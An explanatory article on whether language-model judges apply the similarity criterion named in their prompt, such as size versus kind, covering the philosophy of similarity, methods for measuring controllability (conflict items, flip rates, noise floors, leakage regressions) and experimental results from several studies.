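# Do AI judges follow the similarity criterion they are given? Testing control through prompt instructions

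## What does it mean for a judge to follow a similarity criterion?

A similarity criterion is the respect in which someone compares two things, such as size, topic or meaning. An orange is like a tennis ball in size and like a banana in kind, so there is no right answer to which of the two it is more similar to unless a criterion is given. People switch between criteria easily. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, who cares about an orange's size when working out how many will fit in a basket, and a grocer, who cares about its kind when arranging a shelf.

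Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make many such comparisons. The person who writes the prompt usually states which kind of similarity counts and assumes that the model will apply it. Researchers can test that assumption by changing the criterion, keeping the items the same, and checking whether the verdicts change as the new criterion requires. The extent to which they do is called the model's controllability, or steerability in some papers. Few experiments have measured it for similarity judgments. More have measured it for judgments of safety, toxicity or quality, but those experiments provide only indirect evidence about similarity.

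### Why similarity needs a criterion

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things have some property in common. If they must share all their properties, then no two things are similar.

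Counting shared properties doesn't show which objects are more similar either. Goodman treats a property as a class of objects, so a universe of n objects has 2ⁿ − 1 properties, one for each class with at least one member. Any two objects belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² of these classes. In a universe of three objects, for example, any two share two classes, the one containing only that pair and the one containing all three. By this count, the orange has as much in common with the tennis ball as with the banana or any other object.

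Goodman argues that the importance of a property depends on who is comparing and why. This is his answer to the objection that most of these classes are of no interest and only important properties should count. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. To a thirsty person, a glass of water is more like a glass of water with red colouring than like a glass of hydrochloric acid, even though the water and the acid look the same.

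Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. Naming the frame completes a statement about motion, but naming the respect in which things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "similar in size" only means "about the same size". *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes his essay as saying that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". This is convenient for testing a model, because a prompt that names size turns a vague question into one about diameters, which the tester can look up.

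Medin and colleagues, all psychologists, took the criticism seriously but did not give up on similarity. They pointed out that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well, and argued that comparing two things systematically supplies the respects in which they are compared. Context can also supply these respects. They describe work by Barsalou (1982) in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar in the context of pets than with no context. The respects are also left unspecified when a model is given a neutral prompt, in which it is asked to judge similarity without being given a criterion. The model still answers, and the kind of similarity it uses is its default criterion.

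A more exact picture of what a named criterion should do comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. Tversky represents each object as a set of features and writes the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A and B are the two sets of features. Features that both objects have raise the similarity, and features that only one of them has lower it. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β set how much each of the three terms counts. The weights depend on the task. Someone who has to assess the political similarity of two countries, Tversky wrote, presumably attends to their political features and gives all others a weight of zero.

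The word "presumably" shows that this is an assumption about people, but zero weight is still a useful standard for a model. A model that fully follows the criterion "size" gives no weight to kind. If it still gives kind some weight, a criterion that nobody requested is influencing its judgments, which is called leakage. If the instruction doesn't change the weights it gives to size and kind at all, the model is still using its default.

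Tversky also argued that the other options can change the weights, but the evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% of participants picked Sweden as most similar to Austria and 36% picked Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that Norway made people group the countries differently. A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the studies and found the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller, averaging 4.75%. When they had people rank the options, which removes vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect. A test with only two options avoids this problem.

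Comparing sentences requires a criterion, just as comparing objects does. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) suggest in *C-STS* that sentence similarity "may be inherently ill-defined" without a stated condition.

### What a model judge does

A model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model prompted to compare, score or classify material. Developers use judges where human assessment would be slow or expensive, for instance to grade essays or evaluate translations. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses in which judges assess similarity. They look for plagiarism and near-duplicates, help to sort documents into clusters, and check how much an anonymised text differs from the original. A judge can also compare a text with a reference, such as a model answer, and score how much of the meaning is preserved.

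These uses need different criteria. Two essays that argue opposite sides of the same question belong together in a grouping by topic, but a search for duplicates should not pair them. A team sorting workshop ideas might group them by the problem they address or by the method they propose, and the results could be quite different. If the judge applies the wrong criterion, its grouping will still look reasonable, so the error is easy to miss.

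Most similarity prompts take one of three formats. In a triad task, the judge decides which of two items is more similar to a third. Studdiford and colleagues used three versions of a triad prompt. One ended with "in terms of SIZE", another referred to "the KIND of thing it is", and the neutral version named no criterion. When the reference item is an orange, the correct choice is the tennis ball in the size version and the banana in the kind version.

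An odd-one-out task presents three items and asks which is least similar to the other two. No item serves as the reference, so choosing the odd one out means choosing the most similar of the three possible pairs. For the orange, the tennis ball and the banana, the odd one out is the banana by size and the tennis ball by kind. *Object Space is Embodied* (2024) used this task with people, showing them pictures of three coffee mugs without telling them what to compare.

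The third format is a numerical score, which shows the degree of similarity as a forced choice cannot. But judges use the same scale in very different ways. Aksoy and colleagues negated one sentence in a document and asked judges to rate its similarity to the original from 0 to 100. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90 or more to 99% of the pairs, while the company's older GPT-4o did so for 16%. A duplicate filter with a threshold of 90 would therefore mark nearly all of these pairs as duplicates if it used GPT-5.6 Sol, but few if it used GPT-4o. This makes a drop in score after a change of criterion harder to interpret than a choice that switches from the banana to the tennis ball.

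### Controllability, accuracy, agreement and stability

A judge follows a criterion if it gives its verdict because the prompt names that criterion. Had the prompt named a criterion that called for a different verdict, the judge would have given that verdict instead. Correct verdicts under a single instruction cannot establish this, however many there are. This property, controllability, is therefore separate from three others that evaluations often report. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct under the requested criterion. Agreement is how closely the verdicts match those of people given the same request. Stability means that the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant details of the prompt change, such as its wording or the order of the items.

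A judge that always compares by kind could get every answer right on a test that asks only about kind, agree closely with people and give the same verdicts under every rewording. But when asked to compare by size, it would still pick the banana, the match by kind. The judge has no controllability, and the first test could not reveal this despite showing high accuracy, agreement and stability.

Studdiford and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and found that all three tended to judge similarity by kind under the neutral prompt. When such a model answers correctly after being told to compare by kind, the instruction may have made no difference. Its answers when told to compare by size are much better evidence of whether it follows the criterion it is given.

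According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), evaluations of safety judges have the same weakness. Developers usually check these judges against human labels on a fixed benchmark. Most benchmarks use a definition of safety close to the one that models absorb in training, so a high score does not show whether a judge is following the prompt or its training. To separate the two, Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on the same material while changing the definition of safety. They counted how many verdicts changed, and also measured accuracy under the new definition, because a verdict can change in the wrong direction. The judges mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe.

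The claim that similarity judges would behave the same way is an inference, and it may be too pessimistic. Developers train models heavily on what counts as unsafe, but probably do nothing comparable to make them judge similarity by kind rather than size. The flaw in the benchmarks applies more directly, because it arises for any judgment where the test matches what the judge would do by default.

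A judge can also be controllable but inaccurate. For example, a judge might compare items by size whenever the prompt asks it to, but estimate sizes poorly and rate a plum as larger than a grapefruit. Alloula and colleagues divide judging into two steps. The judge first estimates what the item is, and then applies the stated definition to that estimate. The plum error occurs in the first step. Adding the diameters to the prompt should correct it, whereas a judge that ignores the word "size" would probably ignore the diameters too.

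The results of Studdiford and colleagues suggest that a judge can get many size questions right and still arrange the objects differently from people. They checked size verdicts against the objects' typical diameters. They also used each model's verdicts to build a map in which similar objects lie close together, and compared it with a map built from people's verdicts. Of the methods they tried for controlling the models, prompt instructions produced the most accurate verdicts on both kind and size. But with a plain instruction, the models' maps correlated with the human ones at 0.76 to 0.82 for kind and only 0.34 to 0.63 for size.

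For some comparisons, a judge cannot both agree with people and be stable. Tversky found that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. To match people, a judge has to change its score when the two names swap places, even though neither score is the correct one. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in eight models that are now old, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They asked for scores from 0 to 20 on 21 pairs of countries, using three wordings of the question and four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

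Fewer than one in ten of the 96 combinations met both conditions for matching people: a human-like order effect when the two orders were in separate prompts, and no significant difference when they were in the same prompt. This is weak evidence of a human-like judge, because at the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about five order effects in 96 tests. In GPT-4, the effect was significant with only one of the three wordings, and at only one temperature.

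An unstable judge can also appear controllable. If any change to the prompt changes some of its verdicts, then changing the criterion will too, and a tester who counts only changed verdicts will attribute them all to the instruction. The tester also needs to know how many verdicts change when the criterion stays the same, and whether the new verdicts are the ones the new criterion requires.

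## How can a tester tell whether the judge used the requested criterion?

The main step is to give the judge the same items under two criteria, but a good test also controls for three problems. Some verdicts would change if the same prompt were run again, some depend on which option comes first, and some are right only because the requested criterion is also the judge's default.

### Building the test

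The two prompts should differ only in the criterion. If a tester explains size in a paragraph and kind in a single word, they can't tell whether the instruction's meaning or its length changed the verdicts. Studdiford and colleagues changed only a short phrase between versions of their prompt. They also put each triad in a separate prompt so that no answer could influence the next.

The model must also stay the same across both runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared judges with the versions that replaced them and found that a new version can rank the same objects in a different order. If a provider updates the model between the size run and the kind run, some verdicts may change for that reason alone. The tester should record the exact version and run both prompts close together in time.

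A tester learns most from conflict items, where the two criteria give different answers. For example, the orange matches the tennis ball in size but the banana in kind. If the options were an apple and a beach ball instead, the apple would be the right answer under both criteria, so a judge could ignore the instruction and still be right.

Ordinary material may contain few conflict items, meaning items on which two criteria give different answers. ASSEBench is a collection of records of AI agents at work, and each record in its safety portion has two human labels, one strict and one lenient. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) report in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that the two labels differ for only about 10% of these records. A judge that applied the strict standard perfectly, whatever the prompt said, would still match the lenient label about 90% of the time. Weng and colleagues took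 half of their 300 ASSEBench records from that 10%. The same arithmetic applies to similarity, so a tester should search for conflict items or build them.

Items on which the criteria agree are still worth including, because changing the criterion should not change their verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for testing both stability and sensitivity. A useless judge can pass every stability test by always giving the same verdict, or every sensitivity test by changing its verdict after every edit. With the judges set to similar levels of stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have, a weakness that a stability test alone would have missed. The study kept the criterion fixed and edited scientific claims, so its results are only indirect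 evidence about changed criteria.

A neutral prompt shows which of the two criteria the judge uses by default, so the other is the harder test. But the default may differ for other items. All 46 objects that Studdiford and colleagues used are roughly spherical, so their neutral prompt could not have revealed a preference for comparing by shape.

Next, the tester rewords each criterion, for example as "in terms of size", "by how big they are" and "by diameter". If the judge follows only one of these wordings, it is responding to the phrase rather than to the criterion. The rewordings must be equivalent. "How heavy they are" can seem close to size, but a beach ball is larger than a melon and much lighter. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare rewritten safety policies with the original on six aspects of meaning, and accepted a rewrite only if all three found every aspect unchanged.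 Changing the criterion should produce many more flips than rewording it. The tester needs both checks, because a judge that ignores the prompt also passes the rewording check.

Each triad should appear in both orders, once with the tennis ball first and once with the banana first. If the kind match always came first, a judge that preferred the first option would look like a judge that compares by kind. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shuffled the options at random, which stops order from favouring one answer across the whole set. Running both orders takes twice as many judgments but also shows which individual verdicts depend on order. The tester should decide beforehand how to score those, because a judge that always picks the first option will score 50% if a triad judged correctly in only one order counts as half a point, and zero if it counts as nothing.

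A tester can compare identical items to check whether the procedure can measure similarity at all. Aksoy and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 compare documents with themselves under four prompts. Under three of them, identical documents scored 100 more than 99% of the time. Under the fourth, the model broke each document into short factual statements, and a program calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Identical documents averaged only 58, because the model often extracted different statements from the same text. Pairs that differed by an altered sentence outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40% of the time, so the noise almost hid the alterations. In a triad, the tester can run the equivalent check by offering the reference item as one of the options. An orange is more like an orange than like a banana by any criterion, so this control can expose a broken prompt but can't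 show which criterion the judge used.

Finally, the tester runs each prompt several times. The flip rate between runs of the same prompt is the noise floor, and it is often above zero even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, the noise floor was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a mean flip rate near 14% for both of its judges. A tester can't assume these figures apply to similarity judgments, which may be more or less stable than the quality judgments measured here.

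Noise is also concentrated in close calls. In a pilot, Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of the 50 comparisons, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed roughly a third of the time. Conflict items may be closer calls than items on which every criterion favours the same answer, so the tester should measure their noise floor separately. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

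A tester also needs a rule for how to count unreadable answers. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often returned badly formed output after a rewording. Rewording flipped 7.6% of verdicts beyond the noise floor when they left those cases out, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format prevents most such failures.

### What to calculate

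Write f(x|c) for the judge's verdict on item x when the prompt names criterion c, and c′ for the changed criterion. The expression 1{...} equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Over N items, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x|c′) ≠ f(x|c)}

Alloula and colleagues counted changed verdicts. A tester can calculate this count without knowing any correct answers, so it can't show whether the verdicts changed in the right direction. A judge that picks the size match when told to use kind, and the kind match when told to use size, changes its verdict on every conflict item and is wrong every time.

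A tester can partly address this by checking whether verdicts change in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues calculated the share that did when a safety policy became more lenient. GPT-5.4 mini changed 123 of 200 verdicts, and 122 of those (99%) went from "unsafe" to "safe". This is good evidence that the instruction had an effect, but not that the right verdicts changed. A judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would score 100% without reading the records.

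The tester therefore needs the correct answer to each item under each criterion, written y(x, c). The following rate is the share of the M conflict items that the judge answers as the requested criterion requires:

following rate(c) = (1/M) Σ 1{f(x|c) = y(x, c)}

The sum runs over conflict items only. Accuracy over the whole test mixes this rate with the judge's accuracy on the other items. If k is the share of conflict items and A is the accuracy on the rest, then

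accuracy(c) = k × following rate(c) + (1 − k) × A

With few conflict items, k is small and accuracy barely depends on whether the judge follows the instruction.

The tester should report a following rate for each criterion, because an average hides the most common failure. A judge that always compares by kind scores 100% for kind and 0% for size. With two options per item, the two rates of any judge that ignores the instruction add up to about 100%. A judge that always picks the longer word might score 48% and 52%. Only a total clearly above 100% shows that the judge is responding to the criterion in the right direction.

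A stricter measure looks at both verdicts on the same item. Every conflict item requires a flip, from the answer that c requires to the answer that c′ requires. The share of required flips that the judge makes is

required flips made = (1/M) Σ 1{f(x|c) = y(x, c) and f(x|c′) = y(x, c′)}

The share of required flips that a judge makes can't exceed the lower of the rates at which it follows each criterion. Alloula and colleagues used a looser test, comparing all flips with the number required, and found that safety judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when over 15% should have changed. Counting only the required flips is safer because unnecessary flips on other items can't offset missing ones.

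Some of the flips will be noise. R runs of one prompt give R(R − 1)/2 pairs of runs, and the noise floor J(c) is the share of those pairs in which the verdict differs, averaged over items. Weng and colleagues subtracted it from the flip rate, a correction that matters most for judges that often change their verdicts when the same prompt is rerun. GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without altering its meaning, and 6.8% when they reran the original. Subtracting the noise floor left only about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero.

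For a change of criterion, the better baseline is the average noise floor of the two prompts:

flips above the noise floor = flip rate − ½[J(c) + J(c′)]

Suppose that on some item the judge picks the size match with probability p under one prompt and q under the other. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The third probability exceeds the average of the first two by (p − q)², which is zero only if the instruction did not change the probability of picking the size match.

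Subtracting only the first prompt's noise leaves (q − p)(1 − 2p), which can hide a real effect. If the judge picks each option half the time under the neutral prompt, p is 0.5 and the result is zero, even if the size instruction makes it pick the size match every time. Squaring the difference between p and q shrinks small effects, so a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 contributes only 0.04. When many verdicts are close calls, the rate at which the judge follows the instruction, averaged over repeated runs, shows the effect more clearly.

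A large number of changed verdicts is a good sign when the tester changed the criterion, but a bad sign in a test of bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also counts changed verdicts beyond chance, in twelve tests of bias, and GPT-4o averaged 8.7 per 100. After a change of criterion, 8.7 per 100 would be far too few if most of the items were conflict items. That study calculated its uncertainty by resampling items, and testers of similarity should do the same, because ten runs on 60 items are not 600 independent observations.

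Numerical scores call for a different method, since a score can move slightly without crossing any line. The tester needs two independent measures for every pair of items: r, how similar they are by the requested criterion, and u, how similar they are by the one not requested. A regression then estimates how much each contributes to the judge's score:

score = β₀ + β₁r + β₂u + ε

Here ε is the part of the score that the two measures don't explain. For a judge that fully follows the instruction, β₂ is zero. Otherwise, its size measures the leakage. In an invented example, r and u run from 0 to 1, and a judge told to compare by size scores pairs as 10 + 60r + 20u. An orange and a tennis ball, with r at 0.9 and u at 0, get 64. An orange and an apple that match equally well in size, with u at 1, get 84. The extra 20 points come from similarity in kind, which the judge was not told to consider.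 Repeating the regression under the neutral prompt gives the default weights, and the change from those weights shows the instruction's effect.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a regression of this form for another purpose. It predicted the scores judges gave other models from those models' accuracy and their similarity to the judge. Similarity had a positive coefficient after controlling for accuracy, which is evidence that judges favour models like themselves.

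The method works best when r and u are unrelated across the items. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of β₂ is 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. Measurement error causes a worse problem. If r is an imprecise measure and u is correlated with it, β₂ will include some of the effect that r missed, and a judge with no leakage will appear to have some. For size and kind, the tester can avoid the correlation by choosing objects so that large and small ones are equally common in each category. This isn't fully possible for topic and meaning, because two texts on the same topic can make opposite claims, but two texts with the same meaning can hardly have different topics.

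A related method needs no outside measures. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression of a judge's overall score on the same judge's scores for each criterion in a rubric. The criterion scores explained between 10% and 74% of the variance in the overall score, depending on the judge, and the rest counted as influence from outside the rubric. This probably overstates the outside influence, since the rest also includes random noise. It may also understate it, because outside influence could already have affected the criterion scores.

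Research on text rewriting also distinguishes between doing too little of what the user asked and doing something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) described each text by its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. It split a model's error into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it, called side effects. Side effects remained large even in the strongest models. Rewriting is a different task from judging, so this doesn't show that judges apply criteria they weren't asked to use, but it shows why a single measure of success is not enough.

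### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 100 triads, of which 60 are conflict items for size and kind. On the other 40, both criteria require the same answer. The judge gives these verdicts:

| | Told to use kind | Told to use size |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the kind match (60 conflict items) | 57 | 27 |
| Picks the size match (60 conflict items) | 3 | 33 |
| Correct on the other 40 items | 39 | 39 |
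| Accuracy on all 100 items | 96% | 72% |
| Following rate | 95% | 55% |

The 33 size matches include the 3 that the judge had already picked when told to judge by kind. The judge makes the same mistake on the other 40 items under both prompts. Rerunning either prompt changes 3 of the 100 verdicts.

The judge's accuracy for size is 72%, but 39 of the 72 correct answers come from items that a judge could get right by comparing kinds. On the conflict items, the following rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 68%, so the tester can't rule out the 50% expected from guessing. If the true rate is 55%, the tester would need about 380 conflict items to rule out guessing.

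However, the instruction clearly has some effect. The judge makes 30 of the 60 required flips, and no verdict flips the other way. If the instruction made no difference, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and 30 in the same direction would happen about once in a billion tests. The flip rate over all 100 items is 30%, which is 27 percentage points above the noise floor. The judge's following rates under the two criteria add up to 150%, well above the 100% expected from a judge that ignores the criterion.

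When told to use size, the judge appears to consistently compare some items by size and others by kind. At most 3 of its verdicts on the conflict items changed on a rerun, whereas about half would have changed if it were choosing at random.

Almost the same results could also come from a judge that compared by kind when told to, but always picked the first option when told to use size. Such a judge would be right on about half of the conflict items, and its verdicts would hardly change on a rerun. It would do badly on the other 40 items unless the correct option usually came first. Running each item in both orders would show whether the judge was doing this.

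If order isn't the cause, the tester should look at the 27 conflict items on which the judge still chose by kind. They may be the ones where the sizes are hard to estimate, which the tester can check by adding the diameters to the prompt.

### Where the correct answers come from

The following rate and the regression are only as accurate as the reference answers they use. Measured facts are the most reliable source of these answers, where they exist. Studdiford and colleagues took each object's average diameter from web searches, using the midpoint when a search gave a range. Some types of text similarity can also be measured. Chang and colleagues calculated reading difficulty and length by fixed rules, so that measurement errors would not be mistaken for model errors. A tester could use such rules to find which of two texts is closer in length to a third.

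Even with the facts established, the tester needs a rule for turning them into similarity. Suppose the reference object is 10 cm across and the options are 4 cm and 18 cm. The smaller option is closer by subtraction (a difference of 6 cm against 8 cm), but the larger is closer by ratio (1.8 times against 2.5). Neither rule is wrong, so the tester should leave out triads where the two disagree. The tester should also leave out triads where the options differ by only a centimetre, since objects such as pumpkins and yoga balls vary in size by much more than that. A wrong verdict on these triads would not show whether the judge followed the instruction.

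For topic, style and meaning, the tester can write items with known answers. The reference might be a formal letter asking for a refund, and the options a chatty message asking for a refund and a formal letter about parking. The judge should choose the message when asked to compare topic and the parking letter when asked to compare style. The tester can easily produce many items with known answers and choose how often the criteria conflict.

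Constructed items may follow a pattern that gives away the answer. If the style match is always the longer text, a judge could find it by length. Chen and colleagues found such patterns in five public sets of labels, where simple predictors trained only on the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. Trying to remove a pattern can also reverse it. RewardBench, a test for models that score answers, limited the length of the correct answers, and the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7% of the pairs.

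Changing the criterion gives a test some protection against judges that use shortcuts. A judge that always picks the longer text gives the same answer under both prompts, so it can't do well on both. This protection fails if the judge uses a different shortcut for each criterion, such as counting shared words for topic and looking for "Dear Sir" for style. The tester can try such shortcuts on the items and rewrite any items that the shortcuts solve.

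Human raters are the remaining source of reference ratings, and for similarity of meaning they are often the only one. They need the same instruction as the judge, because people also have default criteria. In *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, people's ratings of sentence similarity depended more on the verbs than on the other words. The researchers couldn't tell whether people generally favour verbs or whether the verbs in these sentences stood out. In either case, ratings collected without a stated criterion are a poor reference for testing whether a judge followed one.

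Raters may not keep to the criterion they are given. When people score essays on several traits, their impression of one trait can affect their scores for the others, which is called a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in people and models scoring the same essays. On one set, the values were 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and the median for the model judges was 0.19. Scoring essays differs from comparing them, but if people rating similarity are affected in the same way, a judge that follows the criterion perfectly will lose marks for disagreeing with them.

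The best protection is to hide the irrelevant information from the raters. In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity*, people rated the shape of pictured objects from silhouettes, internal features from grey pictures with distorted outlines, and meaning from pairs of words. A rater who sees only two silhouettes can't easily let surface details affect a rating of shape. Ratings like these could also supply r and u for the regression. This is harder with text, because removing the topic from a letter without changing its style takes a lot of rewriting.

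Raters will also disagree. Chen and colleagues accepted human answers about whether an edit had changed a claim only when agreement was at least 0.75. A threshold like this removes items with no clear answer, but it also makes the test easier, and the rate at which the judge follows the criterion is then measured only on clear cases. They used human raters because a model that writes the answer key may make the same errors as the models being tested. For example, a judge that compares by kind would get full marks if the model that wrote the answer key also compared by kind.

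## Do models change which items they call similar when told what to compare?

Models do change which items they call similar when told what to compare, but the change is clearer in the share of correct answers than in how the models arrange the items overall. The most direct evidence on words comes from Studdiford and colleagues, who gave three models the same objects under size, kind and neutral prompts. Research on images covers newer models and many more criteria.

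### Comparing round objects by size and by kind

The 46 round objects were 25 artifacts and 21 fruits and vegetables. Size was unrelated to kind, so a judge couldn't infer an object's size from its category. In an early version of the paper, the researchers say they chose triads in which the size answer and the kind answer always differed. Every triad is therefore a conflict item, so accuracy equals the following rate.

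The models were Gemma 2 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to carry out requests. The researchers collected about 2,500 judgments for each method, roughly 5% of the 45,540 triads possible with 46 objects. People judged the same objects by size and by kind.

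According to the early version, the Gemma models leaned towards kind by default but were highly successful at giving the size answer when the prompt named size. The instruction therefore overrode the default on many triads.

### How choices become a map

To turn each judge's choices into a two-dimensional map, the researchers used a method called the crowd kernel, which treats each choice as more or less probable given the distances between objects on the map. If o is the reference object, a and b are the options, and d is the distance between two points, then

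P(judge picks a) = (μ + d(o, b)²) / (2μ + d(o, a)² + d(o, b)²)

where μ is a small constant that keeps the probability away from 0 and 1. Suppose that μ is 1 and that the orange lies 1 unit from the tennis ball and 3 units from the pumpkin. The map then gives the tennis ball a probability of (1 + 9) / (2 + 1 + 9), or 83%. A program moves the points around until the choices that the judge actually made are as probable as possible. The 2,500 judgments were about five times the minimum needed for a reliable map.

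The direction and scale of such a map mean nothing, so two maps can't be compared point by point as they stand. Procrustes alignment solves this by shifting, rotating, flipping and resizing the model's map until each object lies as close as possible to the same object on the human map. The fit is

R² = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − mᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

where hᵢ is the position of object i on the human map, mᵢ is its position on the adjusted model map, and h̄ is the centre of the human map. The square root of R² is the Procrustes correlation. It is 1 when the maps have the same shape, but it doesn't fall to 0 when they are unrelated, because the procedure always looks for the best fit. For 46 objects, two random maps would score about 0.17 on average.

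### Correct answers without human-like maps

The table shows how closely each model's map matched the human maps.

| Prompt and human map | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind prompt, human kind map | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Neutral prompt, human kind map | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Size prompt, human size map | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Neutral prompt, human size map | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

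All three models matched the human kind map well when told to compare items by kind, but they did nearly as well with a neutral prompt that named no criterion. Naming kind made no difference for Qwen. Naming size improved the match with the human size map only for the larger Gemma model. The smaller Gemma model barely changed, and Qwen matched the size map less well than it had with the neutral prompt.

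Qwen's drop from 0.57 to 0.34 is large but could be due to chance. A standard test that treats the two figures as independent correlations over 46 objects gives a p-value of about 0.17. It is safer to conclude that the size prompt did not consistently increase human likeness, even though it led to many correct answers.

In the early version of their paper, Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people, rather than models, mix the criteria. When people compare sizes, kind still influences them, while a model told to use size can ignore kind almost completely. A judge could then look less human because it followed the instruction, as with the halo effect in essay scoring. The method would exaggerate the difference, because choices based only on size fit on a single line. The second dimension of the model's map would be mostly noise, while people's maps would use it for kind. The influence of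 kind on people's size comparisons would also explain why the neutral maps, which lean towards kind, resemble the human size maps as much as they do.

The other possibility is that the models often misjudge sizes, and in different ways from people. To separate the two explanations, a tester could check whether the objects lie along the model's map in order of their true diameters. If they do, the model is following the criterion, and the human map is the wrong standard for testing whether it does. But if the aim is to predict how people would group the objects, a low match with the human map is a failure whatever its cause.

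### Prompts compared with changes inside the model

Besides using prompts to tell a model what to compare, Studdiford and colleagues tried three methods that change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

To make a task vector, they gave the model 14 solved triads that followed one criterion, with no written instruction, and then an unfinished one. They copied the activation at the end of this prompt into the same place in a prompt that contained only one unsolved triad. They tried this at every layer and kept the layer that gave the most correct answers. The second method, difference-in-means, subtracts the activation after examples of one criterion from the activation after examples of the other, and adds the result to the new prompt. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which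 are active at once. The researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to prompts about size or kind and strengthened it. They could do this only for the smaller Gemma model.

If the paper's regression coefficients are log-odds, the odds of a correct answer for kind were about 8 to 21 times as high with prompts as with these activation methods, depending on the model. For size, they were about 4 to 15 times as high. Prompting also produced the maps that best matched people's for kind, scoring 0.76 or more, while the activation methods scored 0.26 to 0.66. For size, prompting had no reliable advantage on the maps. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.56 and the plain size prompt scored 0.54.

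Adding solved examples to the size prompt didn't help either. The match with the human size map fell from 0.63 to 0.44 for the larger Gemma model, and from 0.54 to 0.14, no better than chance, for the smaller one. Qwen stayed at about 0.33. Examples therefore don't necessarily make a criterion clearer to a judge.

These results come from three old open models that were small even for their time. The researchers randomized the order of the options but ran each triad in only one order, and they tested only one pair of criteria, size and kind. Those two are easy to name and tell apart, so a judge that can switch between them may still fail to separate topic from meaning.

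### What models compare when nobody names a criterion

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) bears on how widely models share the preference for kind. It tested 32 open models on 2,539 word triads, each judged by at least 17 people. The task was to decide which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. This leaves the criterion open, since words can be close because they belong to the same category, the things they name share features, or they often go together.

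The title comes from a triad where category and association conflict. Most people said that "cat" is closer to "meow" than to "rat". Every model that had not been instruction-tuned favoured "rat", the other animal. One triad is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the result for the round objects, where the models also favoured category while people favoured association.

Such disagreements were fairly rare. The average person agreed with the majority on 82% of the triads. When prompted, Gemma 2 9B agreed with the majority on 83%, Llama 3.1 8B on 82% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 79%. The smallest models did no better than guessing: Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 48% and Qwen 2.5 0.5B on 44%.

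But the small models had the relevant knowledge. Linhardt and colleagues also read each model's preference from its internal representations, by checking which option's representation was closer in direction to the third word's. On this measure, at the best layer, the two smallest models agreed with people on 80% of the triads. A weak judge can therefore fail a similarity test because it can't turn what it has learned into an answer, and in that case changing the criterion in its prompt would reveal little.

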